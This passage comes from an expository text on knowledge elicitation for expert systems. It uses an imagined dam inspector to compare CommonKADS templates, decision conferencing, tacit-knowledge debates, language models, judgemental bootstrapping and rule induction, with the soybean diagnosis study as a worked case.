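KADS and its successor CommonKADS turned the modelling view into a working method. According to *Evaluation of workbenches*, researchers developed them between 1983 and 1994 in two projects funded by the European Community. In 2007 Kingston called CommonKADS the most widely used non-proprietary method in the field.

The method draws heavily on an earlier discovery by Clancey. He compared expert systems written for different tasks and in different programming styles, and found the same three-step pattern of reasoning in them, which he called heuristic classification. In a medical example from Studer and his co-authors, a reading of 41 °C becomes "high temperature" (abstract), which suggests an infection (match), which is then narrowed down to influenza (refine). The same steps work outside medicine. The inspector could go from "two litres a minute, up from one" to "growing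 seepage", then to "internal erosion", and finally to a failed filter on the left side.

CommonKADS engineers keep a catalogue of such patterns, called **task templates**. Each template lists the steps of one kind of task and the roles that pieces of knowledge play in it. The lecture slides *Intelligent Systems CommonKADS* (Fensel and Siorpaes, 2010) list templates for diagnosis, assessment, monitoring, planning and several other tasks. Diagnosis means looking for the fault behind a malfunction, and assessment means applying norms to put a case into a decision category.

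The ministry wants every dam in a repair class, so the engineer would probably begin with assessment. The dam is the case, the ministry's safety standards are the norms, and the repair class is the decision. But nobody can class a dam with a wet slope without some idea of why it is wet, so he needs diagnosis as well. The main roles in that half of the model look like this, next to a car example adapted from Fensel and Siorpaes:

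| Role | Car | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The car does not start | There is a wet patch on the downstream slope |
| Causal knowledge | With an empty tank, no fuel reaches the engine | With blocked drains, water builds up inside the dam and comes out on the slope |
| Hypothesis | The tank is empty | The drains are blocked |
| Finding | The fuel gauge reads zero | The drain outlets are dry although the reservoir is full |

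The engineer brings the left-hand column and the inspector fills in the right. He gets more hypotheses by asking her what else could make a slope wet, and findings by asking how she would tell the hypotheses apart. If a hypothesis has no finding beside it, he can see the gap before any case has gone wrong. The MYCIN team's method of running cases and repairing rules could not reveal gaps this early.

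The inspector also has to be able to correct the template itself. In a draft chapter for the CommonKADS textbook, Schreiber and Wielinga recommend comparing the template with the transcript of an expert thinking aloud. Every step in the expert's reasoning should match a step in the template. The inspector's remarks at the foot of the dam fit the diagnosis template fairly well. "Greener here. Soft" is the complaint, Tuesday's rain is a hypothesis, and the dry ground further along is the finding that rules it out. Her pile of photographs labelled "go back tomorrow" does not fit if the engineer has assumed that she makes all her tests on one visit. He then has to add a step in which she waits for the reservoir to rise and looks again. That step might matter a good deal to the ministry, because a dam due for a second look needs an inspector's time but no repair money yet.

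Schreiber and Wielinga divide the work into three stages:

1. **Identification.** The engineer reads the manuals, collects a few typical scenarios and learns the vocabulary. They allow two person-weeks at most, and suggest talking to people who deal with the experts without being experts themselves, because those people have already had to work out what matters.
2. **Specification.** He chooses a template, lists the main concepts of the subject and joins the two, with only a few example rules.
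3. **Refinement.** He fills in the remaining rules and simulates the model on scenarios, on paper or by computer.

The third stage can undo work done in the second. An engineer may define a kind of rule from three examples, expecting to find more, and then discover that there are none when he tries to fill it in. Schreiber and Wielinga prefer templates that have worked in several earlier projects, but they think even a bad one is a useful starting point. They also say that no single correct model exists.

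Some earlier programs fixed the template in software and left the expert only the blanks to fill in. One of them, SALT, helped to build a system for configuring lifts. The expert filled in a form for each design value, without having to learn a rule language. For doors that open from the centre, for example, the expert entered the width of the panel beside the door as (platform width − opening width) / 2, and gave the reason that such doors look best in the middle. According to Studer and colleagues, however, nobody could reliably tell beforehand whether a new task suited a given template, and the programs could not handle a task that needed two templates combined.

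### A model good enough to decide with

Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, reached a similar position through work with company boards. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70 percent of revenue, and over eleven months the board had rejected every proposal to redesign it. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree of what might follow from changing the design or keeping it. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a bad launch as a possible outcome.

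At the next meeting, board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial figures, and Phillips tried their alternatives on a portable computer. The old design came out ahead only if he made three of the changes together, and no one thought all three were right. The board approved the new design without agreeing on the numbers.

In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), Phillips called such a model **requisite**, meaning that it contains enough, in a suitable form, to settle the problem at hand. The people who own the problem look at the results, and if something makes them uneasy, the analyst changes the model. They stop when no one gets new ideas about the problem from the results.

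Phillips later added a second sign that the work is done: the decision-maker has stopped feeling uneasy. In the early 1980s Robb Wilmot, the head of the computer company ICL, had £200 million to divide among alternatives to mainframes. Wilmot and Phillips tried out assumptions on a finished model until Wilmot said he knew what to do and told Phillips to close the computer. Phillips writes that he still doesn't know what Wilmot decided.

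Phillips's model represents what a group of people currently understand about their problem, and they may throw it away once they have decided. A KADS engineer would find that odd, since he wants a program that can solve the next case too. The ministry wants some help with a single decision and some means of reusing the model, because it has to settle one budget this spring and repeat a ranking every year after the inspector has retired.

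### Two days in one room

Groups usually build a requisite model at a **decision conference**. Phillips (2012), in *Decision Conferencing*, says a conference usually lasts two days, with an impartial facilitator building the model on the spot. Phillips credits the format to Cameron Peterson of the consulting firm Decisions and Designs. Peterson was expecting a small team from the Westinghouse lift division, but the managing director arrived with about twenty managers. He worked with all of them for three days, and everyone left with a report the whole group had accepted.

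If the ministry held one for its dams, the official would first send everyone a note explaining the purpose, the stages and what to bring. The meeting would then follow the five steps that Phillips describes.

The group first establishes the **context**. The official explains that he can repair ten dams and that last year the choice went to whoever argued longest. The group then **frames the problem**. Its members decide they are mostly arguing about priorities, so they choose a weighted hierarchy over a table of probabilities. Third, they **supply the content**. The inspector and two colleagues score the dams, while the official and an emergency planner judge how a danger to life compares with the loss of a water supply. At this point, Phillips has the analyst ask whether scores and trade-offs call for different people.

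In the fourth step, the group **explores the results**. With the weights from the inspector's hierarchy, and invented scores from 0 (no danger) to 100, three of the dams might come out as follows:

| Dam | Piping (0.4) | Overtopping (0.3) | Sliding (0.2) | Surface erosion (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denholm | 90 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 74 |
| Birk | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Farrow | 40 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 54 |

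One of the engineers thinks the group has given piping too much weight and overtopping too little. The facilitator moves weight from piping to overtopping and watches the totals, which is a simple **sensitivity analysis**. Denholm stays ahead of the other two until the weight of piping falls below about 0.07, lower than anyone present would go, so the group can stop arguing about Denholm. Farrow overtakes Birk once the weight of piping falls below 0.39. If those two are competing for tenth place, the group should spend its time on this disagreement, because the weight determines which of them gets the place.

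Finally, the group **agrees on a way forward**, which may be a list of nine repairs and a further inspection of the other two dams. Phillips also expects people to leave more committed to the outcome.

The facilitator runs the meeting and the computer but contributes nothing about dams. He keeps time, asks "Why do you say that?", repeats people's positions back to them and returns to the hard subject when the talk drifts to an easier one. He also shows the group its scores as soon as they produce a ranking, which the inspector disputes, saying "Elsdon can't be fourth. You've forgotten the gravel bank." Phillips forbids the facilitator to tell the client what to do or to explain to people why they are behaving as they are. When the leaders of some drug development teams were shaking their fingers at each other, Phillips told them to stop and discuss how well the meeting was going. After ten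 or fifteen minutes of that discussion, they went back to the budget and worked on it properly.

### Whose model is it?

If the knowledge takes shape in conversation, whoever steers the conversation helps to shape it. Studer and his co-authors, themselves modellers, acknowledge that a model depends on the knowledge engineer's own interpretations and will usually contain faults for that reason. The Mountain Chute draft may have been an example.

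Phillips describes doing this himself when he helped a healthcare company compare chemical agents that improve MRI images. The company's experts agreed on the data but could not weight the eight criteria, because the weights depended on the patient. He asked them to imagine a typical patient, and they produced the weights, but then they began to doubt that the result would apply to anyone they treated. Phillips eventually realised that he had brought in the "average patient" from his work for drug regulators, who judge a drug for a whole population, while radiologists choose for one person at a time. The experts replaced the average patient with eight types, each with its own weights. They caught the mistake only because they kept questioning a model that Phillips was ready to leave as it was.

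A template could do the same damage less visibly. At a German workshop in 1991, people asked whether experts have general procedures such as "diagnosis", or whether they don't separate the procedure from the subject. Angi Voss records the question in the foreword to the proceedings, *Contemporary Knowledge Engineering and Cognition* (1992), edited by Schmalhofer, Strube and Wetter. An engineer who expects to find hypotheses in a transcript can read almost any remark as one. Comparing the transcript with the template is therefore a fairly weak check when the same person applies the template and interprets the transcript.

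Groups bring a further difficulty, because people may go quiet when they are tired or the most senior engineer has already spoken, and not only when they have run out of new ideas. Phillips's stopping rule does not distinguish between these cases. Phillips does say in his 1984 paper that a model is more likely to be adequate if the participants hold varied views, argue them out and have a neutral specialist to help.

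The best answer to both problems is to test the model on cases that weren't used to build it. Schreiber and Wielinga suggest that think-aloud transcripts can also supply test scenarios, but a model will tend to do well on a transcript it was built from. The 150 new cases in the PUFF trial were a much better test. At the 1991 workshop, Beate Schlenker and Thomas Wetter proposed treating a knowledge base as a scientific theory and looking for evidence that would refute it. For the ministry, that means searching its records for dams that looked sound by the model's criteria but developed problems anyway.

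Sensitivity analysis relieves some of the pressure on a group to agree about the weights, since its members may still agree on the repairs. But it tests only what the model already contains, so if a junior engineer keeps his doubts to himself, the facilitator can't test them.

A second expert may well supply what is missing. Fensel and Siorpaes warn that experts commonly differ, and they list having several as a risk to a project. Here, though, the engineer wants to find those differences. He will learn most from someone who was not at the meeting and who, before seeing the model, describes how she judges a wet slope. If she trained under the first inspector, she may overlook the same things.

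It is hard to say how well these safeguards work in practice. Phillips's evidence consists of cases with his own clients, and most of these cases end when the client decides, before anyone could know whether the decision was good.

### What counts as an error

On the transfer view, a knowledge base is wrong when it differs from what the expert knows. The engineer may have misheard a rule or left one out, and the expert is the person to ask. Clancey, by contrast, judges a knowledge base by whether it suits its purpose. For a medical program, he wants to check whether the diagnosis accounts for the symptoms that need explaining, not just which disease it names.

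Suppose the model attributes the wet patch at Birk to a blocked drain, and the inspector agrees. The water there is cloudy, and a blocked drain alone would not put soil in it. The model matches its expert, so on the transfer view nothing is wrong, but on Clancey's view it has failed because it does not explain the cloudiness. Conversely, the inspector never had the figure 0.4 in her head, so on the transfer view there is nothing to compare it with, but a modeller will accept it if the resulting list sends the repair crews to the right dams.

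Schreiber and Wielinga separate two checks, "is the model right?" and "is it the right model?" The first is about internal consistency and the second about what the users need. An internally consistent model of why slopes get wet would still be the wrong model for a ministry that has to decide which repairs to do first. Phillips applies only the second check, and his version depends on whether the people in the room still have new ideas. A group can run out of new ideas about a dam that fails the following spring, so for dams his standard should be used alongside records of past failures.

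If a knowledge base is judged by its purpose, the inspector is also no longer its final judge. The official can find an error that she would miss, such as that the list leaves out which repairs one crew could do on the same trip. And a knowledge base that is good enough for next year's budget may be dangerous if an operator uses it to decide tonight whether to lower a reservoir.

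## The view that part of expertise cannot be written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, held that a mature expert mostly has no rules to uncover. On their account, an inspector who says she "just knows" is describing her own mind accurately. Feigenbaum, by contrast, expected patient questioning to uncover an expert's rules, and Clancey expected the expert and the engineer to build a usable description together.

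In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace the search for experts' rules back to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro how he recognised piety. Euthyphro could only give examples. Plato later said such experts had learned the principles in another life and forgotten them. Feigenbaum, like Shadbolt, thought that practice had made the rules automatic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought instead that Euthyphro gave examples because he worked from them.

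### From rules to cases

The Dreyfus brothers first set out their stages of skill in research for the US Air Force. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, drew on flight manuals, interviews with pilots, a study of chess players and an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz. They later renamed some of the stages. The driver example below comes from their later version, and the inspector's column is invented.

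| Stage | Driver | Dam inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear when the speedometer reads 10 | Reports any seepage above a set number of litres a minute |
| Advanced beginner | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Also reports grass that looks too green, once a colleague has shown her several patches |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and time on a bend, decides he is going too fast, then chooses how to slow down | Decides that today's question is whether the drains work, and ignores the rest |
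| Proficient | Feels he is going too fast, then works out how hard to brake | Sees at once that the slope is wrong, then works out what to order |
| Expert | Lifts his foot without deciding to | Sees that the slope is wrong and reaches for the phone |

The hard step is moving beyond competence. A competent learner notices far more than she can weigh, so she has to choose a point of view, and she feels responsible when that choice turns out badly. The brothers think that experiencing these successes and failures gradually replaces her rules with a store of situations, each tied to a response. Someone who stays detached and keeps to the rules gets no further than competence. The brothers estimate that a chess master knows about 50,000 types of position, and Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, gives 100,000 for an expert, both too many for any interview to cover.

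Stuart Dreyfus tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own. This is good evidence that he did not need conscious analysis, but it doesn't settle the argument with Feigenbaum, because rules that had become automatic would also have left his attention free for the sums.

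The two explanations do have different implications for the knowledge engineer. If Feigenbaum is right, the inspector still has her rules, and the engineer may be able to elicit them with better questions. If the brothers are right, an inspector who is asked for rules will recall the ones she learned in training. In their words, "the expert is forced to remember rules he no longer uses." The engineer then mistakenly records these beginner's rules as the expert's method.

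Their 1980 report cites a study of judges that shows how this can happen. The judges followed published guidelines when they set bail and passed sentence in an experiment, but in their own courtrooms they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. An interviewer would probably have been told the guidelines. However, the researchers who watched the judges in court could state simply what the judges relied on, so the example supports observing experts more than it supports the claim that they follow no rules.

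The brothers' claim poses the biggest problem for a weighted criteria hierarchy. "In evaluating elements, experts have no expertise," they write. They describe a ballistics witness who has seen thousands of bullets and has no doubt which gun fired this one. The court wants him to discuss individual marks and the principles connecting them, but he has no expertise in doing that. If the inspector is like him, she can rank two dams well and still be a poor source for the 0.4 weight on piping.

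They do accept that experts reason in two situations. An expert who meets something unfamiliar falls back on rules, and one who has time may question her first impression by trying to see the case another way or consulting a colleague. So on their account, "What else could this slope be?" is a better question than "What is your rule for slopes?" Concrete wording may help too. In a study cited in the 1980 report, 7 of 24 people solved a logic puzzle when it used arbitrary symbols, and 22 solved it when it was about stamps on envelopes.

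The inspector is also probably not an expert in their sense of someone who has stored the actual outcomes of tens of thousands of situations. Even if she had visited all two hundred dams every year for thirty years, she would have made only 6,000 visits, and after most of them nothing happened to show whether she had been right. She may be what they call proficient, meaning that she sees what is wrong without being able to say how she knows, but works out what to do about it by steps she could explain.

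### Whether the model needs everything

The brothers concluded that a program built from experts' rules could beat a beginner but never rival the experts. One of their examples is the draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote with advice from leading players. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said that the program could defeat any amateur and give better players a good contest.

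MYCIN's success in its meningitis trial is hard to reconcile with that "never", although someone else had made the observations it used. Chess is clearer evidence against the brothers. The sociologist Harry Collins recalls that Hubert Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster. Collins (2024) explains in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that computers won by calculating a little further ahead and estimating the strength of each position. Dreyfus was wrong about what a machine needs to beat grandmasters, though he may have been right about how they play.

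Many engineers would add that they never set out to capture a whole expert. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the inflated expectations of the time with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. A program with only routine competence can still be very useful, because anyone can copy it and keep using it after the expert retires. The ministry might do well to use such a program for its annual ranking and keep a person on call in case a drain stops running.

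Gourlay (2000), in *On some cracks in the “engine” of knowledge-creation*, reaches a similar position by criticising Polanyi. He argues that people can attend to each unnoticed detail in turn. Something may always remain tacit in the long run, but at a given place and time people may have made explicit everything that matters. For the ministry, that could be quite a short list.

This reply is convincing if the builders know where the program's competence ends. That is hard to know when they built the program from what experts could tell them, because nothing in the rules shows what is missing.

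### An anthropologist among the engineers

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, studied how such gaps arise. During extended fieldwork at several academic laboratories, she observed and interviewed knowledge engineers who built expert systems. *Engineering Knowledge* (Forsythe, 1993) reports that the engineers considered knowledge acquisition conceptually straightforward. They blamed its slowness on the long face-to-face sessions with experts, which were inexact and hard to control, and they hoped to automate the sessions. Forsythe thought the sessions were slow because the engineer had to interpret what the expert said and translate it into another form.

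Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at MIT, summarises her findings on what the engineers counted as knowledge. They saw it as something that experts have and novices lack, stored as rules in one person's head and conscious enough to be reported in an interview. They also assumed that it holds everywhere, so a single expert can represent a whole field. Social scientists, by contrast, expect to find much of what people know in their organisation and culture. They watch people at work and compare what they see with what those people say.

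In the dam case, suppose an operator at Birk calls the inspector whenever the lower path gets muddy. The inspector has relied on his calls for years, but she would be unlikely to list them among the things she knows about dams, and a knowledge engineer who looks for rules in her head has no reason to ask about them.

In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe found a similar selectiveness in how the engineers talked about their own jobs. They used the word "work" for only some of what they did, and then studied the experts' work in the same selective way. For example, an engineer who doesn't count his own phone calls as work will probably not ask about the inspector's phone calls.

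She connected these omissions with a familiar weakness of expert systems. Builders said that their programs "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning they do well within a narrow range and fail abruptly outside it. Suppose the ministry abolishes the operator's post at Birk. Nobody rings about the path, the inspection record stays clean, and the model moves Birk down the list just as the dam becomes more dangerous. Forsythe argued that the engineers' unexamined assumptions about knowledge and work had helped to produce the cliff, which they saw as a purely technical problem.

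This is plausible, but fieldwork in laboratories can't show how many failures came from such assumptions and how many from the limits of rules or a lack of money. To find out, someone would have to give two teams the same task and let only one watch the experts at work. Some knowledge engineers, including Clancey and Shadbolt, also thought quite differently from the people she studied.

Roy's related objection is that other AI researchers had already written that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and has to leave something out. Forsythe's engineers seemed unaware of this. Roy suspects that their tools were the reason, since people who can store only formal rules may come to define knowledge as formal rules. He agrees with Forsythe that extraction loses and distorts what experts know. He expects expert systems to remain advisers for the time being, and the ministry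 wants only an adviser.

James Fleck responded to Forsythe in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she answered with the essay *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*. The title suggests that she thought scholars in science and technology studies (STS) were misdescribing her own discipline. AcaWiki's summary of her collected essays, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, says that she reveals herself in the exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar". This is probably worth remembering when reading the contrasts that Roy lists, in which the social scientists always have the better view of knowledge.

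Builders' assumptions can also change during a project. The website We Count summarises a later ethnography in which developers building an AI hiring system alternated between excluding and including experts' knowledge, as working with the technology made people reflect on how they knew things.

### Collins's three kinds

Collins spent decades studying which knowledge really cannot be written down and why, which is a more useful question for the engineer. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Nobody built a working copy from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something essential by talking to people who already had one.

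In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins admits that his earlier writings mixed up three kinds of tacit knowledge, which differ in what keeps them from being explicit.

**Relational tacit knowledge** goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or not realising what the other person needs to hear. It includes much of what the laser builders passed on in person, and the inspector's knowledge of the contractor who laid bad filters. Collins thinks people can make it explicit fairly easily, a bit at a time. Most of an elicitation session is spent doing this.

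**Somatic tacit knowledge** is unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the radius of the turn must be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No one can ride by working this out, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might. The inspector's sense of how the ground gives under her boots could be similar. She may never be able to describe it when asked, but an engineer could push a probe into the slope beside her and find out which readings match what she calls "soft".

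**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of his work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal before it is unacceptable, because that depends on the people who eat bread. Similarly, how much seepage is tolerable from a dam above a village depends on what engineers and the public will accept, and they may accept less after a dam fails elsewhere. The engineer can write down the current limit but not the ability to notice that it has changed, so someone in the profession has to keep revising the knowledge base.

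Collins considers this last kind impossible to make explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day explain it. He stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them. The engineer therefore can't tell in advance which kind of knowledge the inspector has left unsaid, and has to try asking and measuring to see what still can't be made explicit.

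Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins has confused knowledge with the task. A robot that rides by formula doesn't change how a human cyclist knows how to ride, so it can't make her knowledge less tacit. Thornton also doubts that the laser builders' secret was always knowledge. They copied a short wire at the top of the device without anyone knowing that it mattered, and it turned out to be essential. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, also questions what Collins concludes from some of his examples.

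Thornton's point is serious for a theory of knowledge, but it does little to weaken the typology as a guide for engineers, because they mainly want to know whether a model can do the task. The example of the short wire is a useful warning, since an inspector may also have a habit that works for reasons nobody has noticed.

### Who gains from calling it tacit

Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, examines relational tacit knowledge, the kind that Collins finds least interesting. It is often unclear whether someone can't explain a skill or just hasn't, and Lynch argues that people have used this ambiguity in labour conflicts and to protect their professions' autonomy. He wants sociologists to study how people use the distinction in particular disputes, instead of treating tacit knowledge as something that individuals or groups possess.

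Such a dispute could easily arise over the inspector's replacement. Her union might say her judgement takes twenty years to acquire, while the ministry might say the knowledge base now contains it, so a junior with a tablet can do the job for half the salary. Either could be right, but both have a financial interest in the answer. An inspector who fears for her colleagues' jobs also has a reason to tell the engineer that some of what she knows can't be put into words.

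The Dreyfus brothers thought that courts should trust a good expert's record and judgement more and demand fewer step-by-step reasons. That would help an honest ballistics witness, but it would also make it harder to expose a confident one who is wrong.

### What language models change

The brothers aimed their argument at programs made of rules that people had typed in. A language model is a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting a vast number of internal connections. This is closer to their picture of an expert shaped by thousands of cases, so the success of such models is not evidence that experts follow rules. It does count against the idea that computers must stay at the level of a competent beginner.

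Collins used to object that rules taken from experts capture a changing society at only one moment. He now accepts that a language model can keep up with change by learning from new text, and that its training is much closer to human socialisation. He also holds that people can become nearly indistinguishable from members of a group just by immersing themselves in its language, so he can't dismiss a model merely because it lacks physical experience of the field.

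Collins objects to the language that a language model learns from. He argues that small children and research scientists both learn in small groups of people who meet face to face, trust each other and ignore most of what outsiders say, whereas a language model takes in every opinion on the internet and calculates probabilities from them all. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one seemed not to exist and two were altered versions of other people's titles. That version's training data ended in 2021, so the mistake is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but his argument about small groups is less dated.

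*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) develops this view with a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They had decided largely through talk among specialists, which a model trained on text has no access to. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) customised some models to give priority to selected fringe papers, and these models gave fluent answers that contradicted the scientific consensus. Since the researchers had told the models to favour those papers, the result shows how easily someone can steer a model, not how a model without this customisation would judge the same material. It is still a good reason for the ministry to check which old reports it loads into a model.

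*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues, by contrast, that language models can have tacit knowledge themselves. It uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge as implicit rules that causally affect what a system does. This position is compatible with Collins's, because a model could have such rules and still lack what Collins means by collective knowledge. For elicitation, the interesting difference between a model and the inspector is that researchers can look inside the model for its rules.

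Some of the talk that Collins says models lack is missing only because nobody recorded it. If two inspectors left a recorder running in their van for a year, a model could learn from the transcripts what they say about Birk on the way home. Collins suggests that models might acquire something like a child's early socialisation once they understand speech and recognise objects well enough, and current models handle both speech and images. A model may not need an inspector's explanations if it can study what she does. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) explores this possibility with tutors.

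## The view that decisions reveal more than explanations

An inspector may be unable to explain her judgements, but the ministry has thirty years of them on file. On this view, the knowledge engineer should collect her decisions and the facts she had when she made them, and work out how they are connected without needing her reasons. The idea is much older than language models. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, who suggested using formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

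### A formula fitted to past judgements

**Judgemental bootstrapping** means fitting a formula to an expert's judgements and then using the formula in her place. Suppose the inspector has rated eight dams from 0 (no worry) to 100, and the engineer has noted two facts about each. With invented ratings, two dams of each kind might come out like this:

| Seepage | Flow | First dam | Second dam | Formula |
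|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Steady | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Clear | Growing | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Cloudy | Steady | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Cloudy | Growing | 80 | 90 | 85 |

She has never said how much cloudiness counts, but the engineer can work it out. The cloudy dams average 72.5 and the clear ones 27.5, a difference of 45. The same sum for the flow gives 25, so

worry = 15 + 45 (if cloudy) + 25 (if growing)

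With more factors, a computer finds the weights by regression, which picks the formula that comes closest to her ratings overall.

The expert rated the two dams with cloudy, steady seepage 50 and 70, and the formula gives both of them 60. The ratings alone don't show why she scored the dams differently. Perhaps she rated the first one just after seeing a far worse dam, in which case the formula corrects a slip. Early users of the method thought it worked by correcting such slips, because the expert applies a sound policy unevenly and the formula applies it the same way every time. But perhaps she noticed that a drain at the first dam was running freely and nobody wrote that down, in which case the formula loses something she knew.

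In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, then compared both the formula's answers and the psychologist's with the diagnoses that the patients later received on fuller information. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched those diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

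The gain was small, though, as the first row below shows. Dawes collected the figures, which are average correlations with the right answer, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
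| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The results with random weights weaken the case for looking for an expert's hidden knowledge in her decisions. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put all the factors on a common scale and chose the weights at random, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction. These formulas did about as well as the ones fitted to the judges' decisions, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concluded that people contribute by knowing "what variables to look at", and an engineer can often get a list of those variables by asking the expert.

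Dawes held nearly the opposite view to the Dreyfus brothers, who thought that experts judge whole situations well and have no expertise in the elements. He thought that experts are good at spotting and describing the elements and bad at adding them up. He cites a study in which doctors described the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their descriptions predicted survival. This is strong evidence against the brothers' view for this task. They could reply that doctors who seldom learn how long a patient survived lack the experience that makes an expert, but an inspector whose dams hardly ever fail lacks that experience too.

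Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time, and formulas fitted to their predictions were right 72 percent of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the formulas, and 72 percent of the formulas beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

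Simple formulas of this kind work best when the direction of each factor's effect doesn't depend on the other factors. At the inspector's dams, bad filters are a danger unless somebody has put a gravel bank against the foot of the dam, and a plain weighted sum can't represent that exception.

### Rules from classified cases

**Rule induction** can handle such exceptions. The expert classifies a set of cases, and a program searches for if-then rules that give the same answers. Here are five of the inspector's dams:

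| Dam | Seepage | Filters | Gravel bank | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Clear | Good | No | Wait |
| Birk | Cloudy | Bad | No | Repair |
| Crowden | Clear | Good | No | Wait |
| Denholm | Cloudy | Bad | No | Repair |
| Elsdon | Clear | Bad | Yes | Wait |

A typical program looks for the column that best separates "repair" from "wait". Seepage does it perfectly, so the rule is to repair a dam if the water is cloudy. If nobody had recorded the seepage, the program would have split the dams by their filters, found that the ones with bad filters were still mixed, and split those by the gravel bank. The rule would then be:

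> IF the filters are bad AND there is no gravel bank, THEN repair.

Both rules fit all five dams, but they give different answers for a sixth, Gorsley, which has bad filters, no gravel bank and clear water. If the inspector orders a repair there, the seepage rule is wrong and the program has to start again. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, describes the same instability in Expert-Ease, a commercial program of the 1980s, in which adding one more case could produce a rule that tested quite different facts. He also gave the program ten points on a graph, labelled by whether they lay on the line X = Y. Expert-Ease did not find that rule and instead divided the graph into blocks of "yes" and "no" that happened to fit the ten points.

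The case for the method is that experts are better at giving examples of their decisions than at stating rules (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986, *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*). Bloomfield doubted that using examples avoids the difficulty, because someone still has to choose the cases and the columns, and an inspector who cannot say what she relies on may not know which columns to ask for. If the table had no column for gravel banks, no program could discover that they matter. He also warned that a rule can look reasonable to an expert without being the one she uses.

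### Soybean diseases in Illinois

Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in a paper that first appeared in 1980, directly compared the two ways of getting rules. One set of rules was a formal version of what plant pathologists said about how they diagnose soybean diseases. A program induced the other set from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. The experiment covered 15 diseases and described each plant by 35 facts, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. The program learned from 290 cases, and the researchers tested the rules on 340 others.

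In 1983 Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explained the scoring. Each rule gets a number from 0 to 1 for how well the plant fits it. In the stated rules, the signs that the pathologists considered essential carry 0.8 of the score and the supporting signs 0.2. One plant, seen in August with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves, had all the essential signs of powdery mildew and one of the two supporting signs:

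0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

It also had six of the seven essential signs of downy mildew, and one of two supporting signs, which gives 0.79. The system put powdery mildew first and listed downy mildew as an alternative, because the two scores were within 0.2 of each other. The results for the 340 cases were:

| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease came first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
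| Right disease came first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The first row is the usual argument for induction. The pathologists do much better in the second row, because their rules nearly always put the right disease on the list. The rules were poor at ranking diseases with similar signs, roughly as Dawes would have expected. An engineer could sensibly ask the pathologist for the signs and use the cases to decide between diseases whose signs are similar.

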